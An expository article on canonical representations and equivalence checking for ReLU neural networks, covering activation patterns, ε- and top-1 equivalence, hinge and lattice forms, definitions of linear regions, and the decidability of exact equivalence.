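# Canonical representations and equivalence checking for neural network functions

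## What it means for two neural networks to compute the same function

A neural network is a function specified by a list of numbers, its weights and biases, which training sets. The network passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through layers of simple units called neurons to produce one or more output numbers. Many different lists specify the same function. Two networks can have different weights, or even different numbers of layers, and still return identical outputs on every input. Looking at the weights is usually not enough to recognize this equivalence.

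A canonical form removes this ambiguity because it is a representation that is identical for two networks exactly when they compute the same function, much as 2/4 and 3/6 both reduce to 1/2. Equivalence checking means deciding whether two given networks compute the same function, or functions close enough for some purpose. One way to do this is to compute both canonical forms and compare them, though many practical checkers don't use canonical forms. Most results on either subject concern networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, t).

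### ReLU networks and activation patterns

A ReLU network alternates two kinds of step. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases: Tᵢ(x) = Aᵢx + bᵢ. The ReLU function then acts on each entry separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones by zero. If σ stands for this entrywise operation, a network with k affine maps computes

f = Tₖ ∘ σ ∘ Tₖ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T₁,

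which is how Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write it. Each application of σ marks one hidden layer, so this network has k − 1 of them.

A function f computed by a ReLU network is continuous, because affine maps and the ReLU σ are. It is also piecewise linear: its domain splits into finitely many polyhedral pieces, and f is affine on each. The activation pattern at an input records whether each neuron's output is positive (1) or zero (0). Across all inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU either always passes its argument through unchanged or always returns zero, so f is a single affine map on those inputs. Linear inequalities define this set of inputs, because each neuron in the first hidden layer receives an affine function of the input, and the pattern determines its sign. Given those signs, each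 neuron in the next layer also receives an affine function of the input, and the same holds for every later layer. A network with s neurons has at most 2ˢ patterns, so there are finitely many pieces.

Take one input and two neurons:

S(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

For x ≤ 0 both neurons are off, the pattern is (0, 0) and S(x) = 0. For 0 < x ≤ 1 only the neuron computing max(0, x) is on, the pattern is (1, 0) and S(x) = x. Above 1 both are on, and S(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The pattern (0, 1) never occurs, since x − 1 cannot be positive unless x is. Gaps like this are normal. In a six-neuron example that Stargalla and colleagues work through, only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. (How to get from patterns to "linear regions" is a separate matter, with several competing definitions.)

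### One function, two architectures

The network S clips its input to the interval from 0 to 1. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, set beside it a network with two hidden layers of one neuron each:

D(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)).

D also clips its input to the interval [0, 1]. If x < 1, the inner ReLU outputs 1 − x, so the input to the outer ReLU is 1 − (1 − x) = x. The outer ReLU then returns 0 if x ≤ 0 and x if 0 < x < 1. If x ≥ 1, the inner ReLU outputs 0, so the input to the outer ReLU is 1 and it returns 1. So D(x) = S(x) for every real x, although D has two hidden layers and S has one.

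| Input | Common output | Pattern in S | Pattern in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0 < x < 1 | x | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| x > 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The activation patterns of D and S differ at every input. An activation pattern is a property of the network rather than the function, and two networks that compute the same function may have no patterns in common. Reordering neurons or rescaling their weights cannot turn D into S, because the two networks have different numbers of hidden layers and these operations don't change that number.

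Whether two networks compute the same function also depends on which inputs are considered. On the interval [0, 1], 1 − x is never negative, so the inner ReLU of D has no effect, as Zhang and Bölcskei point out. On that interval, but not outside it, D and S both equal the function x, which needs no hidden layer.

### Three notions of equivalence

Any claim that two networks f and g are equivalent therefore needs a stated domain X. Three notions are in common use.

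*Functional equivalence* on X means f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. Other names for it are strict or exact equivalence.

Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on X if their outputs differ by less than ε for every x in X. For networks with several outputs, this definition requires a norm, commonly the largest absolute difference in any one output or the sum of the absolute differences.

A classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Two classifiers f and g are *top-1 equivalent* on X if they predict the same class for every x in X.

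Functional equivalence implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose one classifier gives class A the score clip(x), the function that D and S share, and gives class B the constant score ½. A second classifier gives the scores x and ½. Both predict A exactly when x > ½, so they always agree on the class, but the difference between their scores for A grows without limit as x increases. A third classifier gives the scores x + 0.01 and ½. Its scores are always within 0.01 of the second classifier's, but at x = 0.495 the second predicts B and the third predicts A.

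| Scores compared | Domain | Functional | ε-equivalent, ε = 0.1 | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (clip(x), ½) and (x, ½) | [0, 1] | yes | yes | yes |
| (clip(x), ½) and (x, ½) | [0, 1.05] | no | yes | yes |
| (clip(x), ½) and (x, ½) | all reals | no | no | yes |
| (x, ½) and (x + 0.01, ½) | all reals | no | yes | no |
| (x, ½) and (x + 0.01, ½) | [0.6, 1] | no | yes | yes |

Definitions of equivalence for classifiers need to be precise about softmax and tied scores. Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, can drop it and compare the raw scores when only the chosen class matters. To handle ties, they require the reference network to have a unique top class, while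 Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, choose the tied class with the lower index. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, require every top class of f to also be a top class of g. Read literally, that condition is not symmetric. It holds if f has constant scores (1, 0) and g has constant scores (1, 1), but fails if the two networks are swapped.

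ε-equivalence has a more basic defect, which Kleine Büning and colleagues and Eleftheriadis and colleagues both note: it is not transitive. The functions x, x + 0.06 and x + 0.12 show this for ε = 0.1, since each neighbouring pair passes and the outer pair fails. An engineer who compresses a network twice and certifies each step at ε has certified only 2ε overall.

### Who needs to know

The largest group of users replaces one network with another. For example, an engineer may prune a tested or verified network (delete weights or neurons) or quantize it (store the weights in fewer bits) to fit it on a smaller device. Teuber and colleagues also list retraining and training a small "student" network to imitate a large one. Exact equality is usually too strict a requirement in these cases. Kleine Büning and colleagues observe that two training runs of one architecture are unlikely to produce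 the same function, because training is random. They therefore check ε- or top-1 equivalence only on balls around clusters of training data, reasoning that disagreements far from any input the network will receive hardly matter.

Equal accuracy on a test set does not show that two networks compute the same function. If the original gets ten questions in a hundred wrong and the compressed copy gets ten different ones wrong, both score 90 percent, but twenty answers have changed between right and wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with showing in 2024 that compressed language models can match the accuracy of the original even when many individual answers change.

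An auditor may want more than a yes or no, such as the exact set of inputs that a classifier puts in a given class, or the set on which two classifiers differ. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* describes decision structures from which an auditor can read both sets. Theorists ask when two trained models are distinct at all, and exact functional equivalence is the right notion for that question. Zhang and Bölcskei connect exact equivalence with what an observer can infer about a network from its inputs and outputs alone.

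### Canonical forms and normal forms

Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, introduce canonical forms with the example of checking whether two lists contain the same set of numbers by sorting both and comparing the results. They distinguish canonical forms from complete invariants. A complete invariant assigns the same value to two objects exactly when the objects are equivalent. A canonical form is a complete invariant whose value for each object is a representative of that object's equivalence class, as the sorted list is. For neural networks it makes sense to use "canonical form" for both, since a good description of a network's function may be a formula or a diagram rather than another network.

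ε-equivalence cannot have canonical forms, because having the same form is a transitive relation and ε-equivalence is not. Canonical forms work for functional equivalence, and for top-1 equivalence given a fixed rule for breaking ties.

A normal form is weaker than a canonical form. It is a standard shape that every object can be put into, possibly in several ways. Fortnow and Grochow treat the two terms as synonyms, but the distinction is useful. For example, one standard shape for Boolean formulas is an "or" of "ands". The formulas "x or y" and "x or (y and not x)" both have that shape and mean the same. Likewise, a weighted sum of ReLUs is a standard shape for network functions of one variable, and S(x) and ½·max(0, 2x) − max(0, x − 1) both have that shape and compute the same function. The literature on networks is not always strict about the difference. *Functional Similarity Metric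 for Neural Networks* (2026) requires only that a canonical form be unique or tend towards uniqueness, which allows a small number of representatives per function.

The truth table is the familiar canonical form for Boolean functions. Once the order of the variables is fixed, two formulas compute the same function exactly when their tables agree in every row. But a function of n variables has a table of 2ⁿ rows, over a billion for n = 30, however simple the function is. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, observed that the canonical representations then used in circuit design always had exponential size, while the more compact ones were not canonical, which made equivalence difficult to test. He proposed a kind of decision diagram that is canonical and often small.

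ReLU networks with a single input have a canonical form of their own, and it runs into similar trouble. A continuous piecewise-linear function ψ with breakpoints τ₁ < … < τₘ and successive slopes s₀, …, sₘ satisfies

ψ(t) = ψ(τ₁) + s₀(t − τ₁) + Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁)·max(0, t − τⱼ),

an identity that *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) calls the classical hinge representation. If the slope really changes at every listed breakpoint, the function fixes all the numbers in the formula. (A function without breakpoints needs only its slope and its value at 0.) For the network D the breakpoints are 0 and 1, the slopes are 0, 1, 0, and ψ(0) = 0. Out comes max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), which is S. The shallow network of the pair is the hinge representation of the deep one.

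Depth makes the hinge representation long. The function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and each time it is applied to its own output, the number of linear pieces on that interval doubles. Applying it 20 times takes 40 neurons and produces 1,048,576 pieces, each with its own entry in the representation.

### Why existence is the easy part

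If a program can compute a canonical form, equivalence is decidable, because the program can compute the form of each network and compare the two. The converse also holds, by an argument that has little to do with neural networks. Suppose all weights are rational, so every network has a finite description, and some procedure decides functional equivalence. A program can then list all networks in order of description length, breaking ties alphabetically. To find the canonical form of a network N, it tests each entry in turn against N and stops at the first equivalent one. The search must end because N itself is on the list. Two networks lead to the same entry exactly when they are equivalent, so that entry is a canonical form.

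Fortnow and Grochow call this the first canonical form. They report that Blass and Gurevich noted in 1984 that, if the only requirement is computability, an equivalence relation that has a decision procedure, a complete invariant, a canonical form or a first canonical form has all four. This is probably no longer true when each must run in polynomial time. For example, if every relation with a polynomial-time complete invariant also had a polynomial-time canonical form, there would be a fast randomized algorithm for factoring integers.

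Functional equivalence of ReLU networks with rational weights is decidable, in worst-case time thought to be exponential, so these networks have computable canonical forms. One such form is found by listing all networks from shortest description to longest and taking the first that is equivalent to the given network. This gives the shortest description of the function in the chosen encoding, but the search is impractical. For a network described in 8,000 bits, or roughly a thousand eight-bit weights, it may have to test about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates for equivalence. A truth table is also impractical because it has far too many rows, although each row is easy to compute. A verifier needs a form that is both compact and quick to compute. The difficulty of equivalence checking limits how far this is possible, since a canonical form that was always quick to compute would make equivalence quick to decide.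 A slow computation can still be worthwhile if the verifier runs it once and uses the result to answer many questions.

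## Describing a network by the regions on which it is linear

The hinge representation lists the breakpoints of a one-input function and the change of slope at each. It extends to any number of inputs as long as the network has only one hidden layer. Such a network computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where neuron i has input weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and output weight aᵢ. Each neuron's contribution is affine on either side of the hyperplane wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0 and bends along it. (With one input a hyperplane is a point, with two inputs a line.) A neuron with wᵢ = 0 adds only a constant. The bend of any other neuron shows up in f unless aᵢ = 0 or other neurons that bend along the same hyperplane cancel it.

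### Which bends survive

Stargalla and colleagues use this observation to decide in polynomial time whether a one-hidden-layer network is affine. First sort the neurons into groups that share a hyperplane. Two neurons belong together exactly when the weights and bias of one are a nonzero multiple of the weights and bias of the other. In each group pick a reference neuron r, write g(x) = wᵣ·x + bᵣ, and let cᵢ be the multiple for neuron i, so that neuron i computes max(0, cᵢg(x)). Let P be the sum of aᵢcᵢ over the neurons with cᵢ > 0, which switch on at the same side as r, and N the same sum over the neurons with cᵢ < 0. Because max(0, −g) = max(0, g) − g, the whole group contributes

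N·g(x) + (P − N)·max(0, g(x)).

The bend cancels exactly when P = N, and f is affine exactly when this holds for every group.

In the network f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, −2x + 1) − max(0, 2x) + max(0, −2x), the first two neurons bend at x = ½. With g(x) = 2x − 1 as reference, the first has a = 1 and c = 1 and the second has a = −1 and c = −1. This gives P = N = 1, so their sum has no bend and equals 2x − 1. The other two neurons bend at x = 0. With 2x as reference, they give P = N = −1, so their sum is −2x. The network therefore computes the constant −1.

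Bends on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. Each hyperplane has points that lie on none of the others, and near such a point the rest of the network is affine, so the jump in slope there comes from one group alone. The function therefore determines which hyperplanes survive and how sharply it bends along each. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* uses this to rewrite every one-hidden-layer network as

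f(x) = v·x + c + Σⱼ αⱼ·max(0, uⱼ·x − tⱼ),

with unit vectors uⱼ, nonzero coefficients αⱼ and hyperplanes that are all different.

The sign of each pair (u, t) still has to be chosen, because (u, t) and (−u, −t) describe the same hyperplane and switching between them changes the affine part v·x + c. A rule such as "the first nonzero entry of uⱼ is positive", together with a fixed order for the list, makes the form canonical. For rational weights, scaling each normal so that its first nonzero entry is 1 is more convenient, since this also fixes the sign and avoids square roots. Two one-hidden-layer networks then compute the same function on the whole input space exactly when their lists agree, and the lists can be computed in polynomial time.

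The list depends on the domain. On a ball, it excludes hyperplanes that miss the interior, and the affine part includes their neurons instead. For example, the clipping function has hyperplanes x = 0 and x = 1 on the real line but none inside the interval [0, 1], where its list is empty and its affine part is x. The canonical coefficients can also be much smaller than the original weights. If the output of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the slope can jump by at most 2L across a hyperplane, so |αⱼ| ≤ 2L however large those weights are.

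### From activation patterns to polyhedra

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives a piecewise-linear function of the input, so its output bends along a surface that itself has kinks. A list of whole hyperplanes cannot describe that surface in general, but describing the network one activation pattern at a time still works.

Stargalla and colleagues illustrate this with a network on two inputs whose biases are all zero. Its first layer computes p = max(0, x), q = max(0, y) and r = max(0, −y). The second layer computes max(0, −p + q − r), max(0, q) and max(0, r), and the output is the first of these minus the second plus the third. Consider the pattern in which the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off. In the first layer, this pattern requires x > 0 and y > 0, which makes the layer's outputs x, y and 0. The second-layer neurons then receive −x + y, y and 0, so the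 pattern also requires y > x. Where x > 0 and y > x, the network's output is (−x + y) − y = −x.

The same procedure works at any depth. Fixing a pattern amounts to replacing the ReLUs of each hidden layer by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ of ones and zeros. The linear part of the resulting affine map is the product AₖDₖ₋₁Aₖ₋₁…D₁A₁, and the required signs supply one linear inequality per neuron. If the inequalities have no common solution, the pattern never occurs. Going through all the patterns of the example shows that the network computes

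F(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

F is 0 where x < 0 < y, −x where 0 < x < y, and −y everywhere else.

### Six meanings of "linear region"

F has three formulas but seven activation patterns, and the literature has counted both kinds of thing, and several in between, as linear regions. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use. The table counts the regions of F under each of them, and also those of two one-hidden-layer functions:

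H(x, y) = max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y),

B(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

| Kind of region | Definition | Depends on | F | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with a given activation pattern | Network | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | Network | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Convex region | A full-dimensional piece of a subdivision into polyhedra, with as few pieces as possible | Function | 4 | 6 | 4 |
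| Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | Function | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | Function | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Affine region | A largest set of full dimension on which the function is affine, connected or not | Function | 3 | 5 | 3 |

For any network, the counts never increase from one row to the next, and the three examples show that each step can reduce them. Two of the seven activation regions of F are only half-lines, on which y = 0. Two of its five proper activation regions are neighbours with the same formula, −y. The region where F equals −y is not convex, so a subdivision into polyhedra has to cut it. H is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin, so the union of the closed quadrants is connected but the union of the open ones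 is not. B is a bump that is zero on both sides of the interval from 0 to 2, and only the last definition counts the two sides as one region.

A function can have far more connected pieces than affine formulas. In *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions*, Zanotti (2025) shows that a function of d variables with n different affine formulas has at most on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ connected pieces, and constructs functions that come close to this bound.

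A closed connected region can extend into the interior of another. F is zero on the half-line y = 0, x ≥ 0, because −y is zero there, so the closed region with value 0 continues along this half-line into the interior of the region with formula −y. Open connected regions never do this. Stargalla and colleagues trace several small errors in published lemmas and algorithms to confusion about such details. One algorithm was meant to produce the closed connected regions by merging any two activation regions that touch and have the same formula, but they point out that a closed connected region need not be a union of closures of activation regions. Their corrected version computes the open connected regions instead, by merging only proper activation regions that share a wall, meaning a common boundary piece of dimension one less than the input space.

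### A unique cover, and how to write it down

Open connected regions are the natural basis for a canonical form. Stargalla and colleagues prove that they are the only smallest cover by connected, *regular open* sets, where f is affine on each set and the closures of the sets together fill the input space. A set is regular open if it equals the interior of its own closure, which rules out sets with missing points or slits. Without this condition, the plane and the plane minus the origin would both be smallest covers for an affine function of two variables.

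To prove this, we start with any smallest cover. Each set S in the cover is open and connected, and f is affine on S, so S lies inside one open connected region R. Each region contains at least one such set, because the closures of the sets must cover it. A smallest cover therefore has exactly one set per region. The closure of S alone must cover R, so S and R have the same closure. Two regular open sets with the same closure are equal, so S = R.

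Subdivisions into convex pieces are not unique in this way. The region where F equals −y spans an angle of 225 degrees at the origin. Any ray from the origin that points strictly between the directions (−1, −1) and (1, 0) cuts this region into two convex wedges, which divides the plane into four convex pieces, the minimum possible. There are infinitely many of these minimal subdivisions and no reason to prefer one.

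This matters when storing the regions in a file. A convex polyhedron of full dimension can be described by its list of linear inequalities with the redundant ones removed, and this list is unique up to scaling and order. A non-convex region has no single list of this kind, so a unique encoding also needs a rule for cutting the region into convex pieces. One rule that depends only on the function is to extend every wall between two regions to a full hyperplane and cut along all of these hyperplanes. For F the walls lie on the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x = y, which cut the plane into six sectors. Writing the inequalities with integer coefficients in lowest terms and listing everything in a fixed order then gives a canonical form for functions with rational coefficients.

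The rule gives six pieces when four are enough, and the excess can be much larger in higher dimensions. Even without any excess, a list of regions can be far longer than a description of the network itself. Fifty hyperplanes in general position cut ten-dimensional space into about 13.4 billion cells. If a one-hidden-layer network has fifty neurons, each bending along one of these hyperplanes, then every cell is a separate region, while the canonical list of hyperplanes has fifty entries.

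### Recording only the breakpoints

Another description records where the affine maps change instead of the maps themselves. It uses a *polyhedral complex*, a finite collection of polyhedra that meet only along whole common faces, chosen so that f is affine on each polyhedron. Two neighbouring polyhedra of full dimension share a wall. Because f is continuous, the gradients on the two sides can differ only in the direction perpendicular to the wall, so one number per wall describes the change. Its size is the length of the difference between the gradients, and its sign is positive if f is locally convex across the wall and negative if f is locally concave. A complex with these numbers attached is a *weighted polyhedral complex*.

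For max(0, min(x, y)), an example from Tran and Wang (2022), in *Minimal Representations of Tropical Rational Functions*, the walls are three rays from the origin. The weight is +1 on the rays in the directions (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the function rises from zero. On the diagonal between them the formula changes from x to y, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the bend is downwards, so the weight is −√2. Multiply each weight by the unit vector along its ray and add:

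(0, 1) + (1, 0) − √2·(1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 0).

The vectors along the rays must sum to zero. The gradient returns to its starting value after a full circle around the origin, so its jumps add up to zero, and the vectors are these jumps turned by 90 degrees. In higher dimensions the same condition, known as *balancing*, holds around every face whose dimension is two less than that of the space.

Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich (2024), in *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions*, also prove the converse, that every balanced choice of weights on a complex that fills the space comes from a piecewise-linear function. The construction starts with the zero function on one polyhedron and adds the prescribed bend each time it crosses a wall. Balancing guarantees that two routes to the same polyhedron give the same result. The construction could start with any other affine function instead,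 but nothing else can vary, so the weights determine f up to an affine term. The value and gradient of f at one point off the walls determine that term.

Once the walls of weight zero are removed, the breakpoints and their weights depend only on the function. Writing them down still requires a convention, because a wall need not be convex. For example, the function max(0, min(z, max(x, y))) bends along the plane z = 0 only where x or y is positive, a nonconvex region covering three quarters of the plane.

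One can also compute the jumps from a network's weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, build a complex layer by layer, cutting each polyhedron wherever the input of some neuron in the next layer changes sign. They follow earlier authors in calling it the canonical polyhedral complex, but it depends on the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can have different complexes. If only one neuron switches at a wall, the jump is the length of the gradient of that neuron's input times a sum over all paths of active neurons from that neuron to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

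We can check this on the two-layer clipping network D(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)). Its inner neuron switches at x = 1, where its input has slope −1 and the path to the output has weight −1, so the slope of D changes by |−1| · (−1) = −1. The outer neuron switches at x = 0, where its input has slope 1 and its output weight is 1, so the slope changes by +1. The shallow network S has the same two slope changes.

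Some walls of the network's complex may have weight zero, as both did in the example that added up to −1. Grillo and Montúfar show that, for almost all choices of network weights, a wall has weight zero only where every neuron of some layer is off. Methods that recover a network's weights from its function start from the jumps at the walls with nonzero weight.

### Formulas built from maxima and minima

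A single formula can replace the list of regions. Ovchinnikov (2002), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, proves that every piecewise-linear function on a closed convex domain is a maximum of minima of its *components*, the affine functions that each agree with it on some open set. This formula is called the max–min or *lattice* form. The clipping function has components 0, x and 1, and its lattice form is max(0, min(x, 1)).

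To build such a formula, we cut the domain along every hyperplane on which two components are equal. Inside each cell, the components have a fixed order and f equals one of them. For each cell, we take the minimum of all components that are at least as large as f there, and then we take the maximum of these minima over all cells. For the clipping function, the cells are x < 0, 0 < x < 1 and x > 1, and the corresponding minima are min(0, 1), min(x, 1) and min(x, 1). Every step depends only on the function, so this full lattice form is canonical once we fix an order for listing components and terms.

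It is also long. Xu, van den Boom and colleagues (2016), in *Irredundant lattice representations of continuous piecewise affine functions*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a lattice form to contain nothing superfluous, and explain how to remove terms, and components within terms, until it does not. But removal can end in different places. The formulas

max(min(3x − 2, 4), min(x, 1 + x/2))

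and

max(min(3x − 2, 4), min(x, 4), min(1 + x/2, 3x − 2))

define the same function of one variable. Dropping any term or any component from either formula changes the function. The short forms are therefore normal forms, and only the full one is canonical.

The other standard formula is a difference of two convex functions. In *tropical* algebra, addition is the maximum and multiplication is ordinary addition, so division is subtraction. A tropical polynomial is then a maximum of affine functions, or equivalently a convex piecewise-linear function, and a difference of two of these is called a tropical rational function. A convex piecewise-linear function has a canonical form, because its list of affine functions is unique once the redundant ones are removed, but a difference f = g − h is never unique, because adding the same convex function to both g and h leaves f unchanged.

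It is easy to get from a lattice form to a difference. If f is the maximum of terms h₁, …, hₘ, each a minimum of affine functions and hence concave, then, as *Discrete piecewise linear functions* (2008) shows,

f = Σₖ hₖ − minᵢ Σₖ≠ᵢ hₖ.

Both parts are concave, so negating and swapping them gives a difference of convex functions. For the clipping function, the terms are 0 and min(x, 1), and the identity gives min(x, 1) − min(x, 0). Negating and swapping these parts gives max(0, −x) − max(−1, −x). Adding x to both parts then gives max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which is the shallow network again.

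The simplest way to write f as a difference g − h is a candidate for a canonical form. A pair (g, h) is minimal if no other pair has fewer affine pieces in one function and no more in the other. Tran and Wang show that for functions of one input, the minimal pair is unique up to adding the same affine function to both g and h. In this pair, g accounts for all the upward bends of f and h for all the downward ones. Brandenburg and colleagues show that the same construction works for one-hidden-layer networks with any number of inputs. In the canonical list of hyperplanes, the neurons with positive coefficients form g and those with negative coefficients form h.

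Beyond these cases the recipe breaks down, because the upward bends need not be balanced by themselves. In max(0, min(x, y)) they lie on two rays at right angles, and no function bends along those two rays only. Both g and h have to bend somewhere else as well, in such a way that the extra bends cancel, and there is a choice of where. Tran and Wang give two pairs:

max(0, min(x, y)) = [max(0, x) + max(0, y)] − max(0, x, y) = max(x + y, x, y) − max(x, y).

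In the first pair, g bends along the whole of both axes. In the second, the extra bend lies on the ray in direction (−1, −1), which exactly balances the two upward rays. The second pair is simpler because its functions have three and two affine pieces, compared with four and three in the first. For functions on the plane whose pieces are all cones with a common tip, adding a single balancing ray always gives a minimal pair, which Tran and Wang call the canonical representation.

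Minimal pairs are not unique in general, and measuring pairs by volume does not make them unique. *Minimum volumes of tropical rational functions* (2024) gives a function on the plane with at least two different pairs of minimum volume. Brandenburg and colleagues refute a conjectured extension of Tran and Wang's planar construction to higher dimensions, and report that no known finite procedure always finds a minimal pair. They instead search within a fixed complex. If g and h may bend only along its walls, the possible pairs form a polyhedron, every minimal pair is one of the polyhedron's corners, and a program can list the corners.

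A last variant allows any weighted sum of maxima. Koutschan, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity*, prove that for n inputs, maxima of at most n + 1 affine functions suffice, all of them components of f, and that sums of maxima of fewer functions cannot represent max(0, x₁, …, xₙ). These sums are not unique without further rules, since identities such as max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x) can rewrite one sum as another.

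The clipping function looks like this in each form:

| Form | Clipping function | Unique for each function? |
|---|---|---|
| Affine part and hyperplanes | Affine part 0; coefficient +1 at x = 0, −1 at x = 1 | Yes, with a fixed orientation; one hidden layer only |
| Open connected regions | 0 on (−∞, 0), x on (0, 1), 1 on (1, ∞) | Yes as sets; non-convex regions need an encoding rule |
| Weighted breakpoints | Jump +1 at 0, −1 at 1; value 0 and slope 0 at x = −1 | Yes as weighted sets; non-convex walls need an encoding rule |
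| Full lattice form | max(min(0, 1), min(x, 1)) | Yes, with a fixed order |
| Shortened lattice form | max(0, min(x, 1)) | Not in general |
| Difference of convex functions | max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) | Minimal pair unique up to a shared affine term for one input or one hidden layer, not in general |
| Weighted sum of maxima | 1 + max(0, x) − max(1, x) | No |

### Computing regional and lattice forms

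Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that produces the first of these descriptions from a network, and often the lattice form as well. Their networks take inputs between 0 and 1, use ReLUs in the hidden layers, and clip each output to the same range. The algorithm works recursively through the layers. For each hidden neuron, it assumes that the ReLU's input is either at most zero or at least zero, adds the corresponding inequality to a list, and passes the resulting affine functions to the next layer. For each output, it considers three cases, in which the value before clipping is below 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. Each complete set of assumptions yields a polyhedron and the affine function that the network computes on it.

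With fifty hidden neurons and one output there are 3·2⁵⁰, or about 3.4 quadrillion, sets of assumptions. Most are inconsistent, so no input satisfies them. Preto and Finger therefore use linear programming after each layer to test whether any input still satisfies the inequalities, and abandon the branch if none does. They also do not split into cases for neurons that cannot change sign on the input cube.

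A lattice form can be built from the list by taking, for each region, the minimum of all affine functions that are at least as large as the region's own function there, and then taking the maximum over all regions. This is the construction described above, except that the regions come from the network and may be too coarse for it. If two affine functions cross in the interior of both their regions, and no suitable third function lies between them, the formula can give wrong values. The *lattice property* rules this out. It requires that, for any two regions, some function in the list is at most the first region's function on the first region and at least the second region's function on the second. When the property fails, splitting regions where their functions cross eventually establishes it. Given a list with the property, the lattice form and a corresponding logical formula can be built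 in polynomial time.

Preto and Finger ran the algorithm on 1,100 random networks with up to ten hidden layers of up to ten neurons each. Only one network violated the lattice property. It had five layers of five neurons, and 36 pairs among its 91 regions failed the test. This suggests that splitting is rarely necessary for small random networks, though trained networks might behave differently.

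The output is not a canonical form, because its regions depend on how the network is built and not just on the function it computes. For example, adding and subtracting max(0, x − ½) leaves the function unchanged but splits a region at ½. A canonical list would require merging neighbouring regions that have the same formula, then encoding the merged regions by a fixed rule.

Size is the more serious obstacle. The number of regions grew much faster with width than with depth. The largest list, with 1,852 regions, came from a network with five layers of ten neurons, while networks with the same fifty neurons in ten layers of five never exceeded 228. Preto and Finger expect the format to have scaling problems on networks of practical size. Counting the regions without listing them is also intractable in general, even for networks with one hidden layer.

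## How hard exact equivalence is to decide

A checker can compare networks f and g without listing their regions by building a single ReLU network that computes f − g. This *difference network* runs f and g side by side on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. If f has fewer hidden layers than g, extra layers can pass f's output along unchanged, using the identity t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). The networks f and g compute the same function exactly when the difference network outputs zero on every input, so the checker only has to decide whether that one network computes the zero function.

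### A procedure that always finishes

Suppose the difference network has s neurons and rational weights. The checker goes through all 2ˢ candidate activation patterns, each a vector of zeros and ones. For each pattern, the network reduces to a single affine map on the region defined by a list of linear inequalities. The checker uses linear programming to determine whether this region has full dimension and, if it does, tests whether the affine map is zero. A nonzero map on such a region proves that f and g differ. If every such map is zero, f and g are equal, because f − g is continuous and the closures of the full-dimensional regions cover the input space. To compare the networks only on a cube, the checker adds the inequalities that define the cube.

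Five neurons are enough to compare the clipping networks D and S. The first layer computes max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x), and the second has one neuron for the output of each network. Only four of the 32 vectors occur, one of them only at x = 1. The other three cover x < 0, 0 < x < 1 and x > 1, where the difference between the outputs is 0 − 0, x − x and 1 − 1 respectively.

Each linear program can be solved in polynomial time because the numbers in it stay short enough. Stargalla and colleagues show that if the network has k affine maps, no layer wider than w (counting the input), and parameters whose numerators and denominators have at most b bits, then each coefficient of a collapsed affine map needs at most 4k(w + 1)²b bits. The procedure therefore takes time 2ˢ times a polynomial in the size of the network.

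Logic gives a second proof of decidability. The statement "for every x, f(x) = g(x)" involves only real numbers, addition, multiplication and order, and Tarski found an algorithm that decides all such statements. Valluri and Campbell (2021), in *On the space of coefficients of a Feed Forward Neural Network*, apply the same theory to the weights and show that, within a fixed architecture, polynomial equations and inequalities describe the set of all weights that reproduce a given function. An algorithm can therefore also decide whether some smaller architecture computes the same function, but the general methods are far too slow for networks of useful size.

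### Where the difficulty begins

A problem is in P if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Equivalence is in coNP because one activation pattern can certify that two networks differ, provided that its region has full dimension and the difference between the networks is not zero on that region.

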